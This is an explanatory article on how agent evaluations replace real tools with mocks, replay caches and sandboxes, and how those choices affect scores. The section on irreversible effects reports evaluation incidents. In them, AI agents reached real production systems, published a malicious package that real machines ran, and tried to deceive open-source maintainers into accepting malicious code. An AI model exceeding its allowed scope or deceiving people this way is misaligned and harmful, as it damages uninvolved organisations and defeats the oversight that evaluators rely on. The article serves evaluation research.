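# Mocked tool calls in agent evaluations

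## What is a mocked tool call?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The model produces only text. To read a file or send a message, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The program is meant to execute the request and return a *tool result*, the text or data that the tool produces. In a mocked tool call, the result comes from a substitute for the real tool, called a *mock*. The mock may be a sentence that a developer wrote beforehand, a stored reply that the program looks up, a simplified copy of the service, or a second language model that writes a plausible answer.

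Developers use mocks mostly in evaluations, where they give a model a series of tasks and score the results. With mocks, the test doesn't affect real files or customers, and developers can rerun it from the same starting point. What developers can conclude from the score depends on which part of the real tool the mock leaves out.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the Claude models, sets out the loop in five steps:

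1. The program sends the model the user's message and a description of each tool, including a schema of the arguments that the tool takes.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls and a marker showing that it has stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The program runs each tool and packs the output into a tool result.
4. The program sends the original messages, the model's reply and the new tool results back to the model.
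5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model stops for another reason, for example because it has written its final answer.

For example, a small agent might have four tools. `list_files` takes a directory, `read_file` and `delete_file` take a path, and `write_file` takes a path and some content. The folder holds a single file, draft.txt, and the user asks the agent to rename it report.txt. None of the tools renames files, so a sensible run lists the folder, reads the draft, writes its text to report.txt, and deletes draft.txt. If the agent makes one call per reply, it goes through the loop four times before its closing message to the user.

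The model never runs anything. Anthropic points out that it receives only the tool's schema and the returned result, never the tool's code. If the program returns "File written" at step 3 without writing to disk, the model gets the same text that a real write would have produced. Tools that run on the model provider's servers are an exception. For instance, Anthropic executes web searches itself, so the developer's program has no step 3 to alter, and an evaluator who wants a mocked search has to define a separate search tool.

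### States, actions and observations

Researchers describe the loop with notation borrowed from decision theory. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark of how well language models can imitate tools, use two functions. Let *s* be the state of the environment before a call and *a* the action, here the tool call with its arguments. Then

s′ = T(s, a)  and  o = O(s, a).

The transition function *T* gives the new state *s′*. The observation function *O* gives *o*, the tool result that goes back to the model. For the file agent, *s* is the contents of the folder, and the renaming task runs as follows.

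| Action a | New state s′ | Observation o |
|---|---|---|
| `list_files(".")` | unchanged | "draft.txt" |
| `read_file("draft.txt")` | unchanged | "Sales rose in May." |
| `write_file("report.txt", "Sales rose in May.")` | folder now also holds report.txt | "File written" |
| `delete_file("draft.txt")` | folder holds only report.txt | "File deleted" |

The first two calls don't change the state, so T(s, a) = s. The last two have *side effects*, which are changes outside the conversation. A failed call usually doesn't change the state either. For example, deleting a file that does not exist only returns an error.

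Liu and colleagues add one more input to both T and O, for things such as the clock, and treat the two functions as deterministic once that input is fixed. A file listing that shows the current time needs this input, because the same call on the same folder gives a different result a minute later.

The model receives *o* and never *s*. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), which applies the same pair of functions to company databases, warns that a tool's response may omit state changes and effects on other records. For example, "File written" doesn't show whether `write_file` has just overwritten an older report.txt. *ProgAgent* (2026) splits the full state into two parts. The first contains databases, workspace files and executable tools, and the second is the interaction history. Here, *s* covers only the first part. After a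 crude mock of `write_file`, the history contains "File written", but the folder contains no report.txt.

A real tool computes both T and O. A mock replaces one or both, and its *fidelity* is how closely its results and state changes match the real tool's.

### Dummies, stubs, spies, mocks and fakes

Programmers faced the same problem long before anyone built agents on language models. Code that charges a credit card or sends email is awkward to test for real. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, calls any stand-in component a *test double*, after the stunt double who replaces an actor in a dangerous scene. The double need not behave exactly like the original. It has to offer the same interface, and it can leave out whatever the test at hand does not use. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, an essay that takes over this vocabulary, lists five kinds:

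- A *dummy* fills a slot in a parameter list, and the code never uses it.
- A *stub* gives canned answers. A `write_file` that returns "File written" for any arguments is a stub.
- A *spy* is a stub that also records how the code called it, such as an email service that counts the messages it received.
- A *mock*, in the strict sense, carries expectations about the calls that should arrive. One for the renaming task might expect a single `write_file` followed by a single `delete_file`, and the test fails if anything else happens.
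- A *fake* works, but takes a shortcut that makes it unfit for production. A database held in memory is the usual example, and for the file agent a table matching paths to text would do.

Meszaros divides stubs into Responders, which return valid values, and Saboteurs, which return errors to test how the code handles them. Agent testing applies the Saboteur idea through *fault injection*, which means deliberately making chosen tool calls fail or return damaged data.

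Programmers never agreed on these terms. Meszaros's web page *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* compares his terms with those of nine other sources, which variously call his "test stub" a fake, stub, dummy or mock. Agent developers mostly say "mock" for everything. LangWatch's *Mocking External Dependencies*, a guide to testing agents, uses the word for simulated APIs, databases, tools and services. Its first example uses what the older vocabulary calls a spy. A lookup function returns the record of a user named Alice whatever the input, and the test then checks that the agent called the function exactly once, with the user ID 123.

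Other uses of the term differ more. In *Single-Turn Eval Executor*, a lesson from a programming course, Moss uses "mocks" for tool definitions that have a description and a schema but no function. In *Coding a User Message*, Moss also uses the term for a multi-turn set-up that collects both tool calls and results. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that mocked tools can still execute against real databases or state files. A claim that an agent passed its tests "with mocked tools" therefore doesn't establish whether any tool wrote data.

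### Grading by state and by transcript

Fowler's essay is mainly about how a test checks its result. His example is an order for 50 bottles of whisky from a warehouse that stocks exactly 50. With *state verification*, the test checks that the warehouse has no whisky left afterwards. With *behaviour verification*, it checks that the order called the warehouse first to find out whether it had 50 bottles and then to remove them.

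Agent evaluations have the same two options. *State-based grading* scores a run by what the environment contains afterwards, and *transcript-based grading* scores it by the messages and tool calls in the log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked, though the outcome that counts is whether the database holds a reservation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, grades by state. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has a matcher that grades by transcript. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), it parses the model's call and compares its structure with a reference call.

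Each method can misgrade an agent. A state-based grader of the renaming task checks that report.txt has the right text and that draft.txt is gone. It would pass an agent that deleted the draft first and then wrote the report from the text still in its conversation, although a failed write at that point would have left the folder empty. A transcript-based grader that requires the write before the delete would catch this, but it might also fail an agent that took a valid route nobody foresaw. Some actions, such as reading a file, don't change *s*, so only the transcript shows whether the agent read the draft before deleting it. Fowler makes a similar point about caches, whose state does not show whether a lookup found its answer there.

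*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses final-state grading for its own benchmark but acknowledges in a footnote that checking only the final state misses efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Evaluators can check both the final state and the agent's tool calls. For example, Anthropic outlines a sample evaluation for a refund agent that checks whether the database lists the refund as processed and whether the agent called the tool that verifies the customer's identity.

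The type of mock limits which graders an evaluation can use. State-based grading checks the state of the environment after a run, so it doesn't work with a mock that never updates that state. If `write_file` is stubbed, for example, the folder looks the same whether the agent's run was perfect or useless, so the grader has to rely on the transcript.

### The range of substitutes

Evaluations use substitutes that range from only recording the call to running the real tool on real data. The table lists them in rough order of realism and shows which parts of T and O each one keeps.

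| Substitute | What happens to a tool call | State change (T) | Tool result (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call recorded but not run | The program logs the call and stops. | dropped | dropped |
| Fixed-reply mock | The program returns the same prepared result whatever has happened before. | dropped | replaced by a constant |
| Recorded replay | The program looks up the tool name and arguments among earlier real calls and returns the stored result. | dropped | kept for recorded calls, frozen at the time of recording |
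| Stateful fake | A simplified implementation runs on a data store of its own. | kept in simplified form | kept in simplified form |
| Language-model simulator | A language model writes the result that the tool would have returned. | predicted, or only implied by the conversation | imitated |
| Real tool in a sandbox | The real code runs in an isolated computer environment that the evaluator discards afterwards. | kept, on disposable data | kept |
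| Live tool | The real code acts on the real files, accounts or customers. | kept | kept |

Moss's lesson belongs in the first row because its *single-turn executor* makes one model call, collects the tool calls in the reply and stops. LangWatch's Alice is a fixed-reply mock. *τ-bench* uses stateful fakes, and *Gecko* (2026) lists ToolSandbox and the third version of the Berkeley leaderboard as other benchmarks whose tool outputs depend on earlier calls.

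Real systems often fit two rows of the table. *Firefly* (2026), a method for generating tool-call data, answers calls from a cache of real API outputs. A call identical to a cached one gets the stored output, and a call unlike anything in the cache gets an error. For a near match, a language model either returns a stored output that it judges equivalent or writes a new response based on the outputs retrieved from the cache. In a byte-by-byte check, 78.9% of the responses reaching the agent were exact copies of real outputs.

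The order is only rough because realism has more than one component. For a lookup in data that never changes, a recorded replay returns exactly what the real tool returned, while a hand-written fake may not. The language-model simulator's position is the least certain. It can answer calls that nobody foresaw, but *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes such simulators as prone to hallucination and inconsistent state tracking, whereas environments written in code behave deterministically but require a lot of manual engineering. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that a simulator may give different observations for the same call in the same state, and stores past calls and responses to address this. Liu and colleagues found that a model can give the correct reply but update the state incorrectly. For the file agent, a plain table of paths and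 text would be more faithful than a simulator because it makes neither mistake.

LangWatch distinguishes mocking the tool function from mocking the service behind it. For example, an evaluator can replace `write_file` entirely, or keep its code and replace only the disk it writes to. In the second case, a bug in how `write_file` handles paths will still show up in the test.

### Mocking the model

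All these substitutes replace the tools and keep the model real, but some developers do the reverse. Phoenix, in *Mock the LLM, Keep the Tools Real*, describes a pipeline for producing slideshows in which each full test run against a live model took ninety seconds and cost money. He wrote the tool calls by hand as a script, and a fake model client played them back in order. The real tools then executed the calls, running the renderer and writing image files to disk. In the notation above, the script fixes the sequence of actions while T and O stay real. If a tool is too slow or too expensive, a step can still include a prepared output, which the test harness checks against the tool's declared schema if it has one.

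A test of this kind checks the code around the model. For the file agent, it would check that `write_file` creates report.txt and that the program passes each result along correctly, but not whether a model asked to rename a file would write the new copy before deleting the old one. Phoenix measures that separately, with live model calls on a fixed benchmark. Moss instead tests only which tool the model picks. His evaluation runs none of the file functions, since ordinary unit tests can check them.

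Meszaros had already warned against replacing the part that a test is meant to verify, and advised keeping at least one test that runs without any test doubles. Phoenix first considered a test with both the model and the tools mocked. He writes that it would have been fast but would have passed even if the slide layout was broken.

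## Why not let the agent use the real tools?

Testing with the real tools is the most faithful option, because the agent gets the same results and causes the same side effects as it would in use. Evaluators replace the tools anyway when a side effect can't be undone, when the same call may return something different next month, or when real calls cost too much. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for customer-support agents that uses 281 tools from the catalogue of Dialpad, a business-telephone company. The benchmark mocks these tools because live production tools limit the number of calls, could change real customers' data, and often have no isolated test environment.

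### Irreversible effects

In the renaming task, if the agent deletes draft.txt from a real folder before saving a copy, the text may be gone for good. Even a correct run leaves the folder without the draft, so someone has to put it back before the next run. A backup is enough for one folder, but it doesn't help with an email that has reached a customer or a program that strangers have installed.

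In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had reached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic started the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems in six runs, affecting three organisations in total.

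The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines had live access because Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither noticed until the review in late July, although the earliest incidents date from April.

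In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model compromised a third company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

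Removing the package didn't undo what had happened during that hour. If the exercise had included a mock registry and no route to the real one, the model could have taken the same steps and received the same confirmation, and nobody outside the exercise could have installed the package.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity challenge so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most that the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, it ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case,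 an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

In a number of runs, the prompt was also misconfigured, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding the intended scope. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents exceeded the scope even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

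The two reports imply rates of about 1 run in 23,500 for Anthropic and 1 in 12 for AISI. These rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic searched a large archive of evaluations for successful intrusions, while AISI counted unsuccessful attempts on one hard challenge with open internet access. We also can't use them to estimate how often an office agent would cause harm, since the evaluators had told these models to attack something. But the reports do show that a single run can affect 15 systems unrelated to the test, so a low rate is not enough protection.

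### Results that change between runs

Even if a live tool does no damage, it can spoil an evaluation by changing between runs. If a model scores lower in June than another did in January, the model may be worse or the tool may have changed. ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark that lets agents call a large collection of real web APIs (interfaces through which programs use online services), had this problem within months of its release.

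In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had a language model write calls to the APIs in ToolBench's original collection, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the failed calls were to unavailable APIs, and some failed because the API rejected the caller's credentials. When the researchers reran four methods on one group of ToolBench tasks, all four scored lower than ToolBench's developers had reported.

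Besides dead APIs, another possible cause was inconsistent grading by GPT-3.5, which ToolBench used to judge answers. Three runs of the same model with the same search method got pass rates of 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0%. To isolate the effect of missing tools, Guo and colleagues switched to a more stable grading system and then disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools. Scores fell considerably as they disabled more tools.

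Their remedy was a virtual server that stands between the agent and the APIs. It handles each call in this order:

1. It looks for a stored reply to the same call.
2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply from the API's documentation and up to five stored examples of real calls.

The server stores each new reply for reuse. By February 2024 it held 164,980 replies, of which 136,592 came from new experiments and the rest from ToolBench's data. Because the server also stores simulated replies, a stored reply may not have come from the real service.

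Guo and colleagues then scored ten combinations of model and search method on the 765 of the original 1,100 tasks that language models had judged solvable. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, averaged 53.1% with one search method and 60.6% with the other. The spread around the averages was 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. But they ran each model once and graded its answers three times, so this spread measures the grader's consistency, not the server's. Their evidence for the server's consistency is a separate finding that model performance stayed much more stable under various types of API failure.

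Later benchmarks developed the simulated part further. *SEAL*, another test of API use, also combines a GPT-4 simulator with a cache. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompted simulator with a small model trained on about 95,000 request-and-response pairs, real and synthetic, from more than 7,000 APIs. They measured how close its replies were in meaning to real ones, using cosine similarity on a scale up to 100. For APIs in the training data, the trained model scored 89 to 94, against 53 to 56 for GPT-4o. For successful calls to APIs outside the training data, it scored 70, against 63 for GPT-4o.

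*LiveMCPBench* (2025) returns to real tools. It says frequent interface changes made the tools in ToolBench and similar benchmarks unusable, and it connects its own tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. The protocol standardizes how an agent calls a tool, but the data behind the tool can still change.

### Recorded replay

The cache in StableToolBench is a form of recorded replay. In its lookup table, the tool name and arguments form the key, and the stored result is the value:

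```
Recording:  result = real_tool(arguments)
            table[tool_name, arguments] = result

Replay:     if (tool_name, arguments) is in the table:
                return table[tool_name, arguments]
            otherwise:
                handle the miss
```

As long as the agent makes calls that are in the table, it gets exactly the same text in every run. The last line is the difficult part, because the agent can make calls that nobody recorded.

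Suppose an evaluator has recorded the four calls of the renaming task: list the folder, read draft.txt, write report.txt and delete draft.txt. A second agent makes the first three calls, and the table has a result for each. Before deleting the draft, this agent reads report.txt to check that the copy is complete. The real tool would return "Sales rose in May." The table has no entry for `read_file("report.txt")`, so the check causes a miss that a less careful agent would have avoided.

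| Handling | Reply to `read_file("report.txt")` | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Error | "No recorded result for this call" | The agent may think that the write failed, and repeat it or give up. |
| Default reply | "No useful information" | The agent can't confirm the copy, and the log looks as if the tool had failed. |
| Semantic matching | The stored result of the most similar call, if the matcher accepts one | A loose matcher may treat draft.txt and report.txt as the same file. |
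| Simulation | Probably "Sales rose in May." | The reply is a guess based on the conversation. |

An error at least makes the miss visible. If the program logs it separately from ordinary tool errors, the evaluator can set the run aside or record the missing call. The loose matcher and the simulator would both return the right text and keep this run going. But they might also return that text to an agent that had written the wrong words to report.txt, which would hide the mistake the check was meant to catch.

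*Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines a default reply with semantic matching. Its benchmark, SLATE, has 1,000 simulated e-commerce tools and uses the same kind of table, but a language model wrote the stored results in advance. A matcher accepts equivalent arguments, such as the same date in two formats. Every other call gets an uninformative reply that signals a failed step. Wei and colleagues grade the final outcome so that agents can take different routes to it, but an agent that picks a different, equally suitable tool still gets the failure reply unless the matcher accepts the call as equivalent.

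StableToolBench tries the real API before it simulates anything. This works for lookups while the API is still running. If a tool sends messages or deletes records, calling the real API would cause the side effects the evaluator wanted to avoid.

The table can return a wrong reply without registering a miss. If the second agent lists the folder again after writing report.txt, the call has the same key as its first call, so the table returns only "draft.txt". This happens because the real result O(s, a) depends on both the state and the action, but the key contains only the action. An evaluator could add the earlier calls to the key, but then one different call would make all the later calls miss.

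### Cost

Agent evaluations need many runs, partly because models are inconsistent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The score from a single run of the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. An improvement of 2 or 3 points measured from single runs may therefore be noise.

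Repeating runs multiplies the number of tool calls. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) collected about 154,000 runs from 38 models on four coding benchmarks. One of their prompts for Claude models asks for at least 50 tool calls. If every run made 50, the total would be 7.7 million calls. A web service that accepted one call per second would need 89 days to answer them. Those benchmarks run their tools locally, but an evaluation of similar size on a live service would hit the service's rate limit long before it finished.

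Mocks also take work to build and run. Looking up a stored reply takes almost no computation, but a simulator needs a model call for each new request, and Guo and colleagues mention savings on the simulator as one benefit of their cache. Stateful fakes need programming. Wei and colleagues simulated their tools because they thought implementing every tool in a large library was often infeasible.

### Real tools in a sandbox

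An evaluator can run the real tools without real consequences in a sandbox, usually a container or a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own files and programs. For the renaming task, the evaluator prepares an image, a snapshot of a system with the file tools installed and draft.txt in the folder. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the image. The agent's calls write and delete actual files in that copy, the grader inspects the folder, and the evaluator discards the copy. A call the evaluator didn't anticipate, such as `read_file("report.txt")`, works as it should because it runs the tool's real code.

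Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, works this way. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of each task as an instruction, an image, a known correct solution, grading code, and limits on processors, memory and time.

A sandbox contains an agent's effects only if its boundary is closed. In AISI's tests, no agent broke out of its virtual machine, but the evaluators had left internet access open. Anthropic's evaluators believed their boundary was closed but had not checked it carefully enough. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet access path beforehand and monitoring the evaluations in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

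Some tools can't go into a sandbox. An evaluator can install a database or a compiler there, but usually not another company's payment system. If an agent needs a database and a payment system, the evaluator may give it a real database and a mocked payment system in the same test.

### How sandbox settings change scores

A sandbox resets the files between runs, but the tools still depend on the computer that runs them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose developers recommend an amount of processor power and memory for each task. Anthropic ran the benchmark at six resource settings with the same tasks, Claude model and harness (the program that runs the model's tool calls). The results at three of the settings were as follows.

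| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

At the strictest setting, the system stopped a container as soon as its memory use rose above the recommended amount, even for a moment. Tripling the limit prevented many of these crashes, but the success rate barely changed because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further made new solutions possible. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which works with a generous limit but makes the container run out of memory under a tight one. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects which approach scores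 higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until evaluators document and match their configurations.

Time limits also affect scores. Gupta and colleagues removed both the memory limits and the time limits from Terminal-Bench 2, and success rates rose by roughly 5–10% across models. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version, ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Most of that gap disappeared when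 Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, so it had come mainly from Codex being faster. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

Sandboxes that share a machine can also slow each other down. *TideSand* (2026) describes a test of ten tool calls, each repeated ten times under three allocations of processors and memory. With smaller allocations, the calls took longer and their timing varied more. In a second comparison, some sandboxes had reserved resources while others shared a machine whose promised resources exceeded its capacity. Some final benchmark scores were higher on the shared machine and others were lower. *TideSand* therefore counts execution time as part of a call's fidelity, even if the returned text is correct.

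Sandboxed tasks can decay as ToolBench did if they depend on anything outside the sandbox. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Twelve of the 28 had drifted since release because software packages, APIs or web content had changed. Repairs to these twelve removed the outside dependency where possible and otherwise pinned it to a particular version. All the repairs together changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents stayed nearly the same.

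Evaluators can reduce the noise from resource limits by running the tasks with plenty of spare capacity, then choosing a limit that doesn't affect the scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its time, processor and memory limits this way, following Anthropic's experiment. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or replies that exceed the output limit.

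## What does a single-turn evaluation with mocked tools measure?

A single-turn evaluation measures an agent's first step. The evaluator calls the model once and scores the tool calls in its reply. No tool has to run, so the evaluator doesn't need to configure a sandbox or deal with rate limits on outside services. The score shows whether the model picks suitable tools, fills in their arguments properly and avoids unnecessary calls. It can't show what the agent would do with a tool result, because the run ends before the model receives one.

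### From test case to score

Moss builds this kind of evaluation for an agent with the four file tools from the renaming task and a fifth tool that runs shell commands. *Single-Turn Evaluations*, a chapter of an online book that builds on his course, includes the full code in TypeScript, and a second edition has it in Python.

The evaluator starts with a data file. Each case holds a user prompt, the names of the tools to offer, and a target that lists expected tools, forbidden tools or both. A case for the file agent might look like this:

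```
prompt:           "Delete the old log."
tools offered:    list_files, read_file, write_file, delete_file
expected tools:   delete_file
forbidden tools:  write_file
category:         golden
```

"Golden" marks a clear request that the agent has to handle correctly. The book's other categories are "secondary", for ambiguous requests such as "Show me what's in the project", and "negative", for requests that need no tool, such as one for a joke.

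The executor, the function that runs a case, works through these steps:

1. It puts the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's prompt into a list of messages.
2. It looks up the description and argument schema of each tool that the case offers.
3. It sends the messages and the tool definitions to the model in a single call.
4. It copies the name and arguments of every tool call in the reply into a list.
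5. It stops and passes the list to the scoring functions.

Moss's model receives a one-sentence description of `delete_file`, "Delete a file at the given path", and a schema with one text argument. Since a model never sees a tool's code, developers can test a tool before writing it. Moss compares this to test-driven development, in which programmers write the test before the function.

### The mock as a safe placeholder

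Some evaluators give each mock a prepared reply, such as "File deleted". In a single-turn run, the program stops before sending any reply to the model. The mock therefore only has to take the place of the real function, and "File deleted", "Permission denied" and an empty string all lead to the same score.

A single-turn evaluation still needs mocked tools, because stopping after one step doesn't always prevent the tools from running. Moss and the TypeScript edition both use AI SDK, a software library for calling language models. According to AI SDK's *Tool Calling* documentation, a step consists of one model reply and the execution of any local tools the reply requests. Tools with a function run automatically unless the developer sets up an approval rule.

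The TypeScript edition of *Single-Turn Evaluations* passes the agent's own file tools to the executor with a limit of one step, and describes the test as free of file access. That description is wrong by AI SDK's definition of a step, because a call to `read_file` would read the file, and a deletion case would delete something once the agent has a working `delete_file`. The Python edition avoids this problem because it requests a reply directly from OpenAI's API and contains no code to run the returned tool calls.

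### Scoring the choice of tools

Let *E* be the set of expected tools and *C* the set of tools that the model called. With vertical bars for the number of tools in a set, the scores are

precision P = |E ∩ C| / |C|

recall R = |E ∩ C| / |E|

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2|E ∩ C| / (|E| + |C|).

Precision falls when the model calls unnecessary tools, and recall falls when it doesn't call expected ones. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is.

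The formulas would divide by zero when a set is empty, so the book's code assigns fixed scores in those cases. If the case expects a tool and the model calls none, the score is 0. If the case expects no tools, the score is 1 when the model calls none and 0.5 when it calls any.

The book also has two all-or-nothing scorers. One gives 1 if every expected tool appears in the reply, even alongside others. The other gives 0 if any forbidden tool appears. In *Evaluators*, Moss recommends this second scorer for prompts that should trigger no tool. The table shows hand-calculated scores for four replies. In the last case, all four tools are forbidden.

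| Prompt | Expected | Called | Precision | Recall | F1 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Read draft.txt." | `read_file` | `read_file` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "What does draft.txt say?" | `read_file` | `list_files`, `read_file` | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "List the folder and read draft.txt." | `list_files`, `read_file` | `list_files` | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "What is the capital of France?" | none | `list_files` | – | – | 0.5 | 0 |

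The two middle replies get the same F1, although one did everything the user asked and the other did half. For the question about France, both scorers would give 1 to a model that answered "Paris" without a tool. F1 gives half credit for an unnecessary folder listing, so the forbidden-tool scorer is the better choice for that question.

The agent that only listed the folder might have read the draft next. A reply can contain several tool calls, but only if the model already has the information each one needs. In the renaming task, it has to read draft.txt before it can write the contents to report.txt. If the evaluator still expects all four tools, an agent that sensibly starts with a listing scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4.

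An agent that sends all four calls at once, with invented text for the report, scores 1. AI SDK runs the calls in a reply concurrently by default, so in real use this agent might delete the draft before reading it. The expected set should therefore include only calls that the model has enough information to make.

The scoring code can also be wrong. The F1 function in both editions counts repeated calls separately when counting matches, but only once when counting the tools called. An agent that reads two files to compare them therefore gets precision, recall and F1 scores of 2. In the Python edition of *Single-Turn Evaluations*, the France case names its field `forbiddenTools`, but the code reads `forbidden_tools`, so it finds no forbidden tools and gives a score of 1 whatever the model does.

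The TypeScript edition of *Single-Turn Evaluations* runs every scorer on all five cases and returns 1 wherever a scorer doesn't apply. Only two cases are golden, so the average for golden prompts can't fall below 0.6 even if the model fails both. An evaluator can catch such errors by running the scorers on a few hand-written replies whose correct scores are known.

### A careful first step that scores zero

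Suppose the folder contains draft.txt and server-2024.log, and the user asks the agent to delete the old log. The expected call is `delete_file`. Since the prompt doesn't give the file's name, a careful agent calls `list_files` first. That call isn't in the expected set, so the agent scores 0. An agent that guesses and calls `delete_file("old.log")` scores 1, although no such file exists.

Moss describes a milder version of this in *Analyze Eval Results*. His nine cases averaged 88%, but one scored 0. Its prompt asked the model to remove an old file called backup.txt, and the model called no tool. The case failed again when he raised the model's reasoning effort. He then changed "remove" to "delete", the word in the tool's description. The model called `list_files`, apparently to check that the file was there, and still scored 0. Moss thought the check made some sense but pointed out that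 he had told the model to delete the file.

He suggested adding an instruction to the system prompt that tells the model to delete whenever the user says to, because another system will ask for approval first. AI SDK can provide that approval step, so the instruction may be true. If it isn't, the developer has raised the score by removing a precaution. One course participant got the case to pass with a milder instruction to use the appropriate tool for any file operation. Another ran the case four times on what was probably GPT-4o mini, and the model called `delete_file` every time. Four runs are weak evidence, because a model that called it only half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four.

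Evaluators can raise a score by changing the test instead of the agent. In *Running Evaluations*, Moss gives every secondary case a 1, whichever tools the model calls, because he doesn't want to penalise it on requests he isn't building for. Moving the deletion case into that category would change its score from 0 to 1, but the case would no longer test anything.

A better solution is to accept several first moves. Simply adding `list_files` to the expected set doesn't work, because an agent that made either call alone would get 0.67. Instead, the evaluator writes a separate set for each acceptable move, here E₁ = {`delete_file`} and E₂ = {`list_files`}, and keeps the best match:

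score = max over i of F1(Eᵢ, C).

Now either call scores 1. But someone has to work out the acceptable calls in advance, and an agent that would list the folder and never delete anything also scores 1. The *Tool Selection Accuracy Evaluator* in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't need a fixed list. It marks each call yes or no, depending on whether the conversation and the available tools justify it. Someone then has to check those verdicts too, and Moss expects that this will always require human experts in the end.

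### Starting from a prepared history

The evaluator can also start the test later in the task, because the model's input is a list of messages and the program can put anything in that list. For the log case, the evaluator writes a history in which the user has requested the deletion, the agent has called `list_files`, and the tool has returned both file names. The model then makes its one reply, and the evaluator can now reasonably expect it to call `delete_file("server-2024.log")`.

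Moss describes the same technique for testing which tool an agent picks after the user has asked three times. *Multi-Turn Evaluations*, a later chapter of the book, gives each test case an optional field for such a history. The model reads the mocked result in the history before choosing the next call, so its content matters, unlike that of the placeholder's reply. If the real tool returns full paths or marks folders, the mocked listing should do the same.

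An invented history may contain steps that the tested model wouldn't have taken. For example, an evaluator might write a history for the renaming task in which the agent has called `write_file` without first checking whether report.txt already exists. A model that normally lists the folder first may list it at this point, and lose the point if the evaluator expects `delete_file`. Or it may skip checks too, since language models tend to continue patterns in their input. Either way, the score measures the model's behavior in a situation that its own runs might never reach.

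We can write this as a sum over possible histories *h*:

P(correct next call) = Σₕ P(h) × P(correct next call | h).

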